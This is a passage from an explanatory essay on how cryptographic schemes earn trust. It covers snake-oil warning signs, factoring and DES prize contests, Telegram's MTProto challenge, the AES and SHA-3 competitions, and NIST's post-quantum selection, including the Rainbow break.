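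Curtin allows for exceptions too. A good product may have foolish marketing, and a reputable vendor may show its algorithm only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. But he asks how a non-expert is supposed to know which vendors are reputable. Many governments trusted Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines. Schneier wrote, in the same newsletter as his list, that the NSA had completely subverted the company.

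### Misses

OCB2, the flawed scheme that ISO made a standard, would have passed every one of these tests.

More often the flaw is in how a product uses a good cipher. In a passage reproduced by EncycloSearch, Gutmann imagines a file encryptor that looks respectable because it uses Blowfish with a 128-bit key, but computes that key from a password of eight capital letters. There are only 26^8 such passwords, about 2^38, so an attacker making a million guesses a second could try them all within two and a half days. Gutmann considered such products more troublesome than the old kind because they no longer showed the obvious danger signs.

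The warning signs of an unchecked claim have probably become less useful. By 2019 Schneier had stopped regularly ridiculing bad products in his newsletter, partly because almost everyone had adopted standard cryptographic libraries. A vendor can also read the lists of these signs and replace "unbreakable" with "AES" without asking anyone to examine the product. Nobody appears to have measured how often the signs are right, which would require analysing a large sample of products, some with the signs and some without.

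### What to ask a vendor

The signs indicate missing vetting rather than a flaw, which helps explain the exceptions. Skipjack held up although it was largely unexamined, and OCB2 had a flaw even though many people had studied it. A buyer who sees several signs should assume that he has little more than the designer's word. Even without proof of a flaw, that is a good reason to avoid a product when well-examined alternatives are free.

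A buyer who sees no warning signs still needs evidence that somebody competent has attacked the product. Schneier advises buyers to ask for the reviewers' names and a copy of their report. Curtin recommends checking that the cipher appears in several scholarly publications, and warns against vendors who invent a cipher and build a product around it at the same time. The buyer should also find out what the reviewers agreed to examine, because an audit as narrow as Threema's leaves the design untested.

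## What does an unclaimed prize for breaking a cipher prove?

Schneier lists prize contests as a warning sign of snake oil, yet he told Crown Sterling to prove its claim by factoring a number from such a contest. These positions are compatible because organisers run contests for different reasons. RSA ran its challenges to measure how much computation a known attack takes, and it expected people to win. A vendor who offers a prize usually hopes that nobody will win it, so that he can present the unclaimed money as evidence that no attack exists.

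### The price of factoring

In 1977 RSA's inventors offered $100 to anyone who could read a message encrypted with a 129-digit public key. Martin Gardner published the puzzle in *Scientific American* and wrote that nobody would ever factor numbers of that length (Schneier, *Essays*, 1998). Seventeen years later, about 600 volunteers factored the key in eight months. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* (Atkins, Graff and colleagues) describes the computation and takes its title from the decrypted message.

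Their method, the quadratic sieve, looks for numbers x and y such that N, the number to factor, divides x² − y², instead of trying possible factors one by one. Because x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), the difference x − y often shares a factor with N. For N = 1,649, dividing 41² by N leaves 32, and dividing 43² by N leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by N leaves 114, so N divides 114² − 80². The largest number that divides both N and 114 − 80 = 34 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

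For RSA-129, the volunteers collected remainders, and the organisers then worked out which ones to multiply together. This took 45 hours on a parallel supercomputer, according to the announcement by Atkins and colleagues. Each combination has about an even chance of producing only a useless factor, such as N itself. The first three failed and the fourth gave the answer.

In 1991 the company founded by RSA's inventors began a longer challenge. According to O'Reilly's *The RSA Challenge*, a textbook extract, it had 42 numbers of between 100 and 500 digits. These were named by their length in decimal digits, but the company later added numbers named by their length in bits, so RSA-768 is smaller than RSA-260. The company stopped offering prizes in 2007, but people kept factoring the numbers.

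| Number | Length in bits | Date of factoring | Reported computing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 426 | April 1994 | about 5,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-155 | 512 | August 1999 | about 8,400 MIPS-years |
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | under 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | about 4,900 GPU-days |

A MIPS-year is a year's work for a computer that executes a million instructions a second, and a core-year is a year's work for one core of a modern processor. GPUs are graphics chips that do many calculations at once. The units are not interchangeable, but standards bodies could use the results to estimate how much computing it would take to break longer keys. Factoring RSA-155 showed that 512-bit keys, then common in online commerce, were too short. After factoring RSA-768, the team predicted in an announcement reproduced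 in ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition* that 1,024-bit keys would become similarly vulnerable within a decade. NIST told US agencies to stop creating signatures with such keys after 2013. The prediction was too pessimistic, at least judging by published work, but it let users change keys before anyone had factored one. Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that researchers need to set records regularly to keep recommended key sizes up to date.

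Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260 by posting one of them online. He joked that he had used paper and pencil. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* suggested that he might have been testing random primes, but noted that anyone could verify the result by division. According to Lu's technical account, summarised in Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), he ran the number field sieve, the best known method for factoring large numbers, on GPUs. AI coding agents helped him write and tune the program. The main computation took about two weeks and would have cost roughly $414,000 at market prices. Lu estimated that he had made the sieving about ten times cheaper than the best previously published work.

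Sixteen days later the record fell again. Weis (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to factor an 896-bit number and published the factors in *RSA-896*. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that Weis, an Anthropic researcher, used idle GPUs. RSA-896 was still the record on 1 December 2026, according to the anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026).

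These records are still far from the 2,048-bit keys that people use now. The effort that the number field sieve requires grows approximately as

exp[(64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)].

By this formula, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 90 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260 and would cost nearly $40 quadrillion at Lu's prices. The formula leaves out practical matters such as memory, and it applies only to this method of factoring.

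An attacker may be able to forge RSA signatures without factoring the public number. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that Heninger and others found a way to do this without recovering the private key. For a 1,024-bit key they used about 1,380 core-years of computation, while factoring the key would take an estimated 500,000 to a million. Their attack works only if the attacker can get a device to apply the private key to huge quantities of unpadded data (numbers without the formatting that common signature schemes add). Other researchers had not yet reviewed the work. A factoring contest could not have revealed this attack, because contestants received only the public number and had no such device to query.

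### The price of a DES key

The company behind RSA ran similar contests for DES from 1997 to 1999. It published a ciphertext with the opening words of the plaintext and offered up to $10,000 for the 56-bit key. Nobody needed a new idea, because trying every key was bound to succeed. Volunteers found the first key in June 1997, about five months after the contest opened. Others found another key in 39 days in early 1998. The publisher O'Reilly reports that these efforts linked as many as 22,000 people and more than 50,000 processors.

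The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, then built a machine to find DES keys. US officials had claimed that breaking one DES message would take multimillion-dollar computer networks months, according to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998). The EFF's machine cost less than $250,000, mostly for one-time design and research, according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*. It had more than 37,000 units, each testing keys independently. In July 1998 it found the key in 56 hours, revealing the message "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys."

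The EFF said the machine tested 88 billion keys a second. At that rate, trying all 2^56 keys would take about nine and a half days, so it found the right one after trying about a quarter of them. In January 1999 the EFF and the volunteer network Distributed.Net combined the machine with nearly 100,000 personal computers and found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

Later that year NIST restricted ordinary DES to older systems and recommended Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times. The contests had made it easy to calculate how much time breaking a longer key would take. The EFF's machine would have needed up to 435,000 years to find an 80-bit key. The winners had not exploited any weakness in the design of DES, so a longer key was enough to stop them.

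### Contests as advertising

In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (December 1998), Schneier argued that buyers can learn nothing about security from most prizes. He mainly complained that organisers deny contestants what real attackers have. Jaws Technologies published a ciphertext and offered a prize for the plaintext without explaining its algorithm. FEAL's designers also asked contestants to decrypt a ciphertext. Cryptographers broke FEAL repeatedly, but nobody won the prize. Murphy's attack, for example, required chosen messages, which the contest did not allow.

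Telegram repeated this mistake in 2013. The brothers Pavel and Nikolai Durov had launched the messaging app that year with their own protocol, MTProto, which cryptographers criticised for its unusual combination of old parts. In December Pavel offered $200,000 in bitcoin to the first person who could read his messages to Nikolai. Each day he sent one that contained a secret email address, and Telegram published the encrypted traffic. To win, a contestant had to write to that address by 1 March 2014.

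Contestants in Telegram's challenge could only eavesdrop. Someone who controlled Telegram's servers could also alter messages, replay old ones, or interfere while two users agreed on a key. Moxie Marlinspike, who worked on a rival messenger, responded by deliberately building a protocol from weak parts and challenging Telegram's developers to break it under their own rules.

Within days, a user of the Russian website Habrahabr called x7mz found a serious flaw by reading the protocol's description. In Telegram's "secret chats", two phones used the standard Diffie–Hellman method to agree on a number K that the server could not compute. Both phones then XORed K with a number n that the server had sent them. Users could compare pictures computed from their final keys to check that nobody was intercepting their messages.

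A dishonest server could defeat this check. It would pose as Bob to Alice and as Alice to Bob, and so agree on one number with her, K_A, and another with him, K_B. These differ, so the pictures should differ too. But the server could also send the two phones different values of n, chosen so that

K_A XOR n_A = K_B XOR n_B.

Alice and Bob would then have the same final key and see the same picture, while the server could read everything. Telegram removed the step and paid x7mz $100,000, although his attack could not have won the contest, because contestants were not allowed to act as the server.

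Nobody won the $200,000. Telegram ran a second contest from November 2014 to February 2015, with a prize of $300,000, and let contestants act as the server. This was a real improvement, but contestants still had to recover the text of a secret chat. Nobody won that prize either. In 2015 Jakob Jakobsen and Claudio Orlandi of Aarhus University showed that an attacker could change a ciphertext without changing the message it decrypted to, which a modern encryption scheme should prevent. Telegram introduced a revised protocol in 2017.

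In 2021 Martin Albrecht, Lenka Mareková, Kenneth Paterson and Igors Stepanovs described four more weaknesses, this time in the encryption between the app and Telegram's servers. One let an attacker on the network reorder a user's messages. Another, in several versions of the app, leaked information about a message through the time the app took to process it. The most serious could have let an attacker impersonate the server, but only by sending billions of messages within minutes. Telegram fixed the problems, and the researchers proved that a slightly modified version of the protocol was secure under certain assumptions.

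These later attacks show how little the unclaimed prizes had established, because cryptographers found the flaws by studying parts of the protocol and kinds of failure that the contests did not cover. Most of the attacks were impractical, so they do not show that Telegram's users were in immediate danger.

### Is the prize worth trying for?

Even with fair rules, few experts may enter. Suppose a cryptographer thinks she has a 5% chance of winning $10,000. On average her attempt would earn $500, which at Schneier's 1998 rate of $125 an hour pays for four hours. If a proper examination takes six 40-hour weeks, her time costs $30,000. To break even, she would need a prize of

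$30,000 / 0.05 = $600,000.

With the same chance of success, Telegram's $200,000 would have paid for 80 hours of the analyst's work. Her real chance as an eavesdropper was probably much lower. A rival might also claim the prize first, or an unfamiliar company might refuse to pay. Schneier thought she would do better to take paid work or attack a system that other researchers cared about, since she could publish what she found.

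People also enter for reasons other than money. The winners of the $100 for RSA-129 gave it to charity. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* notes that the team that factored RSA-768 was too late for a $50,000 prize. Lu's far more expensive computation won him no prize. Schneier said the RSA challenges succeeded because researchers already wanted to factor large numbers and the contests drew attention to the work. People may therefore put serious effort into a famous target even when the prize is small, but a new company's cipher is not famous, so its prize has to attract experts by itself.

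The earlier arithmetic for a designer's failed search also applies to contests. If 60% of new designs have a flaw, and a contest has a 5% chance of exposing one, an unclaimed prize lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 59%. If the rules exclude the relevant attacks, the chance stays at 60%. If the contest would expose half of all flaws, an unclaimed prize would lower the chance to about 43%, but the organiser would need evidence that the contest was that effective.

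A contestant who finds a flaw may also keep it to himself. A reply to Schneier on a mailing list, *Re* (1998), pointed out that a capable attacker could earn far more by waiting until the product was in use. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Nobody had publicly factored the challenge number of that length, but this could not refute the rumours, because a laboratory with such a method might have kept it secret. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported that the Anthropic paper at the centre of the alarm had nothing to do with RSA.

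### Better prizes

An organiser who wants to learn something from a prize should publish the whole design and give contestants the powers of a realistic attacker, including chosen messages and control of the server where these matter. He should also fix the rules in advance, let someone independent judge the entries, and pay for partial results. In 1998 Schneier's team offered $10,000 for the best attack on Twofish by anyone outside the team, however incomplete. Such a prize can be informative even if the cipher survives, because the winning paper shows how far its author got.

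The reward should roughly match the work, or the organiser should pay some experts for their time whether or not they succeed. The organiser also needs to record who tried, which methods they used and how long they spent. Schneier asked whether ten people working 100 hours each provide 1,000 hours of analysis or all try the same things. The organiser could find out from reports by people who failed, but not from the fact that nobody claimed the prize.

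Even a well-designed contest may test a scheme only against attacks people already know. In 2021 Microsoft offered prizes for breaking two small versions of SIKE, a post-quantum scheme that NIST was then considering. The prize was $5,000 for the easier version and $50,000 for the harder one. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto solved the easier version within months by a known method and a large computation. Their result helped researchers estimate how much computation the same method would need against full-size keys. The $50,000 prize remained unclaimed until July 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven discovered a new attack that won it. Their program solved the harder version in about six minutes on a single processor core, and it recovered a key for the smallest full-size version of SIKE in about an hour.

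## How did the AES and SHA-3 competitions turn attack into trust?

Cryptographers probably attacked SIKE less because Microsoft offered money than because NIST might have made it a standard. NIST has relied on this motive since 1997. It invites cryptographers to submit schemes, publishes the entries, and lets everyone, including the competitors, attack them for years before choosing a winner. It adopted this procedure to replace DES, whose origins had made many people suspicious.

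### DES and its unexplained parts

In 1973 and 1974 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked the public for a cipher to protect government data. It chose a design from IBM, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM had earlier built a cipher with a 128-bit key, but DES had only a 56-bit key, and the NSA had advised IBM on the design. IBM published the S-boxes without explaining why it had designed them that way.

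Critics suspected the NSA of sabotaging DES. Its short key would let a rich agency try every key, and its S-boxes might hide a trapdoor, a weakness known only to the people who put it there. Bernstein (2024) recounts in *Cryptographic Competitions* that the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie proposed a longer key at a government workshop in 1976. Representatives of Collins Radio and Motorola objected that DES was already near the limit of what would fit on a chip, and a longer key might delay production by a year or two. The Bureau kept the short key. In 1978 a US Senate committee reported that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was enough and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design.

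The critics were right that the DES key was too short, as the EFF's machine later showed, but wrong that the S-boxes were weak. IBM had chosen the S-boxes to resist differential cryptanalysis, making them one of the best parts of DES, but it kept its reasons secret. For years outsiders could not rule out a hidden weakness, so the S-boxes made them trust DES less.

### The call for a new cipher

NIST announced its plan to replace DES on 2 January 1997, held a public workshop in April on how to judge the candidates, and issued the formal call for them on 12 September. It wanted a published block cipher that anyone in the world could use without paying royalties, according to its staff's official account, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001). The cipher had to encrypt 128 bits at a time with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.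 NIST gave the most weight to security, then to cost, which included speed and memory, and then to qualities such as simplicity.

Each team had to supply a full specification, a reference program, and test values that others could use to check their own programs. It also had to estimate how much work an attack would take, analyse the cipher against known attacks, and disclose any patents. NIST presented fifteen candidates from twelve countries at a conference in California on 20 August 1998. *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2014) counts about 50 cryptographers who had worked on them.

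### Magenta

Deutsche Telekom's candidate, Magenta, was broken on the day it was presented. People at the conference had been able to study the other candidates beforehand, but they first saw Magenta in Michael Jacobson's talk. Schneier (1998) reported in *Twofish News*, sent to a mailing list, that six of them wrote a paper attacking it within hours. *Cryptanalysis of Magenta* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) refers readers to a diagram on one of Jacobson's slides, and its attack works on any cipher with the same structure and the same way of using the key.

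With a 128-bit key, Magenta has six rounds and splits the key into two 64-bit halves, K1 and K2. It uses K1 in the first two and last two rounds, and K2 in the middle two. An attacker who knows some plaintexts and their ciphertexts can therefore guess K1 without guessing K2. For each guess, the attacker computes forwards through two rounds from the plaintext and backwards through two rounds from the ciphertext, which leaves only the middle two rounds unknown.

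Each round XORs one half of the block with a value F, which depends on the other half and the key. Suppose that two messages enter the middle rounds with the same right half. F is then the same for both, and it cancels when the attacker compares their left halves:

(L_1 XOR F) XOR (L_2 XOR F) = L_1 XOR L_2.

The attacker will find this difference on the other side of the round if his guess for K1 is right, and almost certainly won't if it is wrong. He needs about 2^33 known messages to expect a suitable pair, so testing every K1 takes about 2^33 × 2^64 = 2^97 operations. Finding K2 afterwards takes at most 2^64 more. Nobody could have carried out 2^97 operations in 1998, but the attack still counted as a break.

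Four of the six attackers had designed rival candidates. Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen co-designed Serpent, and Schneier and Niels Ferguson co-designed Twofish. Rivals attacked other entries too. Knudsen and Rijmen found weaknesses in LOKI97, and three of Twofish's designers attacked Frog.

Cryptographers publicly broke five of the fifteen AES candidates within twelve months, by Bernstein's count. This is unusually direct evidence for Schneier's maxim. Presumably each team had looked for attacks on its own cipher and found none that worried it, yet a third of the teams, most of them professionals, were wrong.

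### From fifteen to one

Nearly 200 researchers discussed the results in Rome in March 1999, according to Dworkin (1999). That August NIST kept five candidates: MARS from IBM, RC6 from RSA Laboratories, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. It published a report explaining the choice (NIST, 1999). Attacks had broken five of the ten rejected ciphers. NIST rejected the other five because it thought the finalists offered a better combination of security, speed and other qualities.

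The finalists then faced about nine more months of public examination. Researchers submitted 37 papers for a third conference in April 2000, and NIST received 136 sets of comments. It put them all online, so the teams could answer criticism and others could judge the answers.

NIST considered giving each cipher a numerical score but decided people would only argue about the weights. It also considered naming a second cipher as a backup. Manufacturers objected that customers would make them build both, and NIST settled on one. On 2 October 2000 it chose Rijndael for its "combination of security, performance, efficiency, implementability, and flexibility". After another period of public comment, NIST announced the final standard in December 2001.

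### How close the attackers came

Nobody had found an attack on the full version of any finalist, so NIST had to compare the ciphers' security using reduced-round attacks, which work only on versions with some rounds left out. A cipher's security margin is the distance between the strongest version that anyone can attack and the full cipher.

| Finalist | Rounds attacked | Total rounds | NIST's view of the margin |
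|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 11 core rounds, or 21 with the outer rounds | 16 core rounds, 32 in all | High |
| RC6 | 15 | 20 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 7 | 10 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 256-bit key | 9 | 14 | Adequate |
| Serpent | 9 | 32 | High |
| Twofish | 6 | 16 | High |

These figures come from Nechvatal and colleagues. Many of the attacks were even less practical than trying every key. The attack on seven rounds of Rijndael with a 128-bit key needed the encryptions of nearly all 2^128 possible blocks. The nine-round attack needed encryptions of chosen messages under the secret key and 255 related keys.

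A cipher's security margin is better evidence of its strength than output that looks random. NIST ran statistical tests on shortened versions of the finalists and found that Rijndael's output looked random after three rounds. A designer who relied on such tests might have stopped at three rounds, even though cryptanalysts could attack versions with seven.

But the margin is hard to measure. MARS surrounds its 16 core rounds with 16 simpler ones that use no key. Attackers who ignored the outer rounds could defeat 11 of the 16 core rounds, or 69%. If each outer layer counts as one round, they could defeat only 7 of 18, or 39%.

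The measure also favours ciphers that few people have studied. Rijndael's designers published a six-round attack with the cipher, adapting one they had used against an earlier design, and other cryptographers extended it. Attackers had no such starting point for a more unusual cipher, so its margin could look larger than it was. Nechvatal and colleagues concede that judging the security of an unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork".

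### Margin against speed

Every extra round makes a cipher slower. Serpent's designers used about twice as many rounds as they thought necessary and argued that this made it the most secure finalist. NIST agreed that its security margin was high, but Serpent was generally the slowest finalist in software.

Bernstein reports measurements by Biham that show how much of the difference came from the extra rounds. On a Pentium processor, Serpent took 1,800 clock cycles to encrypt a block and Rijndael took 1,276. When Biham adjusted both to the smallest number of rounds he considered secure, 17 for Serpent and 8 for Rijndael, Serpent needed 956 cycles and Rijndael 1,021. Other programmers later got the full ciphers down to 800 cycles for Serpent and 320 for Rijndael. The same adjustment then gives 425 and 256, so Rijndael's advantage did not come only from its smaller margin.

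Several commenters wanted NIST to add rounds to Rijndael. NIST refused because the commenters did not agree on how many to add, and because researchers would have had to repeat or estimate many of their speed measurements. Rijndael's designers also thought the existing number of rounds was enough.

Bernstein criticises NIST for choosing an "adequate" margin over a "high" one even though it had called security the most important criterion. NIST could reply that it considered all five finalists secure enough, and that more margin does not help people who find encryption too slow to use. Bernstein himself notes that until 2019, Google exempted phones that ran AES slowly from its rule that Android devices must encrypt their storage. NIST's choice was reasonable on the evidence it had, though users who wanted as much safety as possible had good reason to prefer Serpent.

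### The search for a new hash function

NIST used the same approach for hash functions after Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues attacked SHA-1, the government's standard, in 2005. SHA-2, the newer family of standards, had a related design, and cryptographers feared it might be broken next. NIST held two workshops, published draft rules for comment, and opened the SHA-3 competition on 2 November 2007.

About 200 cryptographers sent in 64 entries by October 2008. NIST accepted the 51 that met its formal requirements, then cut them to 14 in July 2009 and to five in December 2010.

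NIST dropped 37 of the 51 SHA-3 entries in the first cut, most of them because of attacks. The designers of ten had already conceded that their schemes were broken, and cryptographers had announced substantial weaknesses in about 16 others. These roughly 26 entries made up about half the field, a higher proportion than in the AES competition. The other 11 or so lost for different reasons, such as speed. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, told NIST that his team could not make its entry, MD6, fast enough and still prove that it resisted differential attacks.

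NIST relied more on its own judgement in the second cut. When it announced the finalists, it said it had passed over some very fast candidates because something about them made it "nervous", although it knew of no clear attack on the full schemes.

Chang, Perlner and colleagues (2012), in *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition*, explained how NIST chose among the five finalists. They concentrated on attempts to find two inputs with the same hash, or nearly the same one, and rated how thoroughly cryptographers had studied each scheme.

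| Finalist | Rounds attacked | Security margin | Depth of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAKE | 4 of 14 | 71% | High |
| Grøstl | 6 of 10 | 40% | Very high |
| JH | 26 of 42 | 38% | Low |
| Keccak | 5 of 24 | 79% | Medium |
| Skein | 32 of 72 | 56% | High |

The margins in the table depend partly on the depth of analysis, shown in the last column. Grøstl and JH had almost the same margin, but cryptographers had studied Grøstl more than any other finalist, partly because it resembled AES and they could use existing methods. JH was more worrying because its margin was small even though few people had tried hard to reduce it. Similarly, Keccak may have led BLAKE partly because cryptographers had studied it less deeply. In the earlier calculation for a designer's failed search, the depth of analysis affects d, the chance that a search would have found a flaw.

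The attacks were not strictly comparable either. Those on Keccak and BLAKE could be run in practice, while the one on Grøstl would take about 2^120 operations. The attack on Keccak applied to a shortened version of the whole hash function, but those on the other four applied only to an internal component and assumed the attacker had extra control over its input.

NIST chose Keccak on 2 October 2012. It considered all five finalists acceptable and thought none was much better overall than SHA-2. Keccak combined a large security margin with very good speed in hardware. It also worked quite differently from SHA-2, so a new attack on one would be less likely to defeat the other.

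### The dispute over Keccak's parameters

In 2013 NIST proposed changing the winner, Keccak, and lost some of the trust it had gained. Keccak has an internal state of 1,600 bits. In each step it mixes part of the message into some of these bits and leaves the rest, called the capacity, untouched until it scrambles the whole state. A capacity of c bits protects against general attacks of up to about 2^(c/2) operations.

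For a 256-bit fingerprint, Keccak's designers had submitted a capacity of 512 bits, which left 1,088 bits to take in the message at each step. In August 2013 John Kelsey of NIST presented a plan to reduce the capacity to 256 bits, which would let each step take in 1,344 bits, about 24% more. Finding two inputs with the same fingerprint would still take about 2^128 operations, but finding an input that matched a given fingerprint would take 2^128 instead of 2^256.

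Keccak's designers supported the plan, since 2^128 operations are far beyond any attacker's reach. In September, however, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken cryptographic standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Critics asked why NIST was lowering the security of a scheme after the competition had ended. In November Kelsey proposed going back to the original capacities, and NIST published the SHA-3 standard with them in August 2015.

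NIST probably had the better technical case. Its plan did not change the scrambling step, so cryptographers' earlier attempts to attack it remained relevant. Bernstein, who is often critical of NIST, says the final standard aims at a "useless" security level of 2^512 for its longest fingerprints and is slower than necessary as a result. He argues that this harms security if it leads people to use something weaker. But the competition had allowed users to rely on public analysis instead of NIST's good intentions. With its late change, NIST was asking them to rely on both, at a time when they had new reasons to doubt those intentions.

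### Why people did the work

Cryptographers did most of the analysis without payment from NIST. Chang and colleagues write that NIST could never have run the SHA-3 competition without that analysis.

Competitors had a motive to attack each other's ciphers, because each rival they eliminated improved their own chances. Members of the Twofish team published attacks on shortened versions of Rijndael, MARS and Serpent. Trouche and colleagues found that people examine an argument more carefully when they reject its conclusion, and a competitor hopes to reject the claim that a rival's cipher is secure. A competitor's failure to break a cipher is therefore better evidence of its security than a friendly reviewer's failure.

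Researchers who hadn't submitted an entry could still make their names by attacking one. An attack on a version with fewer rounds was worth publishing even if nobody could carry it out, so attackers reported partial success instead of discarding it. Later attackers could build on these papers.

Cryptanalysts could build on one another's work because NIST allowed teams to change their schemes only at set times between rounds. The designers of BLAKE and JH only added rounds to their hash functions, so earlier attacks remained relevant. The designers of Grøstl and Skein changed internal details to stop particular attacks, so Chang and colleagues gave some of the earlier analysis less weight. Schneier's client, by contrast, kept repairing his cipher until the reviewers he had hired had used up their hours.

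The teams also knew in advance that any attack much faster than trying every key would count as a break. The organiser of a prize contest might dismiss an attack as impractical or say that the attackers had used the wrong method, but Deutsche Telekom could not defend Magenta in either way, even though the attack on it took 2^97 operations.

Finally, designers and NIST both had to explain their choices, whereas critics of DES had been left to guess at the reasons behind it. All five AES finalists came with arguments that they contained no trapdoor. Serpent's team, for example, generated its S-boxes from those of DES by a published procedure, so anyone could repeat the steps. NIST's decision still involved personal judgement, but its reports let critics such as Bernstein identify exactly where they disagreed.

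### Where the incentives fail

A competition creates many new schemes, and the few people able to attack them must divide their time. Bernstein therefore doubts that each candidate receives more analysis than it would outside a competition. He quotes European cryptographers who complained in 2000 that the effort spent on the AES finalists was "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years that IBM spent on DES. Eliminating candidates in stages helps because attackers can concentrate on those that remain, but JH reached the last five in the SHA-3 competition with little analysis.

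Competitions may also encourage designers to leave too little security margin. A team risks losing on speed if it adds many rounds, as Serpent did, and risks a break if it adds too few. Bernstein says that designers learn from earlier results to keep the number of rounds within a narrow range. He thought his own cipher, Salsa20, could have a generous security margin and still win only because it was unusually fast.

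A designer who works alone can copy part of the competitions' procedure by publishing a complete specification, leaving it unchanged, stating its security level and giving a reason for every constant. But he cannot supply rivals who gain from breaking his design, or make an attack on an unknown cipher worth a researcher's time. If he hears nothing, he doesn't know whether experts tried and failed or never read his paper. Rijndael's designers knew that experts had tried, because researchers who could not break the full ten rounds published attacks on seven-round versions.

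## How often do public competitions pass schemes that later fail?

No practical attack is known on the full version of AES or Keccak, each the only winner of its competition. But two winners are too few to show how often public competitions pass schemes that later fail. NIST's search for post-quantum schemes is a better test, because it drew 69 complete submissions and cryptographers have been attacking them since 2017.

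### The post-quantum process

In December 2016, NIST called for signature schemes and for encryption schemes that two parties could use to agree on a key. It advanced 26 candidates to a second round in January 2019 and 15 to a third in July 2020, seven of them as finalists. In July 2022 it chose four schemes to standardise and kept four more for a fourth round. It published standards for three of the chosen schemes in August 2024. The fourth, Falcon, was still a draft standard two years later, according to Encryption Consulting (2026).

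In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many of the 69 submissions had been broken by 1 November 2023. He calls a scheme broken if someone has publicly shown that defeating its smallest proposed version takes less work than finding a 128-bit AES key. NIST had set that amount of work as the minimum and estimated it at about 2^143 elementary logic operations.

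He judges only the original 2017 designs and ignores software errors. When the evidence is unclear, he counts the scheme as unbroken. Kyber's designers, for example, estimated that an attack on the smallest version would take 2^151 operations, but said the estimate could be off by a factor of up to 2^16 in either direction. The true figure could therefore be below NIST's minimum, but he still counts Kyber as unbroken.

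| Group | Schemes | Known to be broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken but not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

(The 28 schemes do not match NIST's 26 candidates because some candidates merged several submissions. Bernstein also leaves out two candidates that were new designs with broken ancestors.)

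Most of these failures were serious. For 20 of the 33 schemes, cryptographers had either demonstrated an attack or described one that would take about as long as normal decryption. Two of the early attacks ran faster than the legitimate user's program.

### What the count implies

The earlier calculations assumed that 60% of new designs have a flaw. Of these submissions, most of them by professionals, 48% are known to have one, and any undiscovered flaws would make the true rate higher. Public attacks in the first round, which lasted about a year, exposed 21 of the 33 known failures, or at most 64% of all the flawed schemes.

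Bernstein tested the idea that a scheme NIST chooses after a round of public attack has at least a 90% chance of being secure. If each scheme had a 90% chance, ten or more out of 28 would fail in about one of every 4,000 trials.

Bernstein also found that the schemes NIST chose had failed more often than the full set of schemes that were unbroken at the time. NIST kept ten of the 12 schemes that later failed, but only 18 of the other 36. He calculates that picking 28 schemes at random would have had less than a 1% chance of such a result. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes, which may be less secure.

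This second finding is much weaker than the first. Given the 12 failures, a random choice of 28 schemes would include at least ten of them about 4% of the time, not 1%. The failures were also not independent, as Bernstein concedes. One paper broke four of the ten, all using the same kind of error-correcting code, and another broke two closely related schemes. If each merged candidate counts once, seven of NIST's 24 choices failed, compared with two of the 20 schemes it dropped. A random choice would do at least that badly about 12% of the time.

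Attackers may also have spent more time on the schemes that NIST chose. If they found flaws in six more of the 20 schemes that NIST dropped, the failure rate for dropped schemes would rise to 40% and exceed the rate for chosen ones. Bernstein accepts that this uneven attention could explain the difference and suggests studying how cryptanalysts spend their time.

Bernstein had entered schemes of his own and was in a legal dispute with NIST over its records, so he is not neutral. But he published his data, so others can check his count. The count is convincing evidence that one round of public attack leaves many flaws undiscovered, but it does not show that NIST chose worse than chance.

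### Rainbow

Two of the ten failures came very late. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005, and NIST made it one of three signature finalists in 2020. In February 2022, Ward Beullens showed how to recover a private key for Rainbow's smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

The public key in that version is a set of 64 quadratic equations in 96 unknowns. To sign a message, the signer solves these equations for values computed from the message. This is very hard for anyone who does not know how the signer built the equations. Rainbow's designers had arranged the equations in two layers, which made the scheme more compact than the older Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV) scheme.

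Beullens picked values for the 96 unknowns at random and used them, with the public key, to write down 64 linear equations. For about one pick in 16, some secret vector from the private key satisfies all of these equations. Solving them is easy and reduces the 96 unknowns to 32. A laptop can then solve the remaining quadratic equations. If there is no solution, the attacker picks new values. One secret vector is enough to work out the rest of the key.

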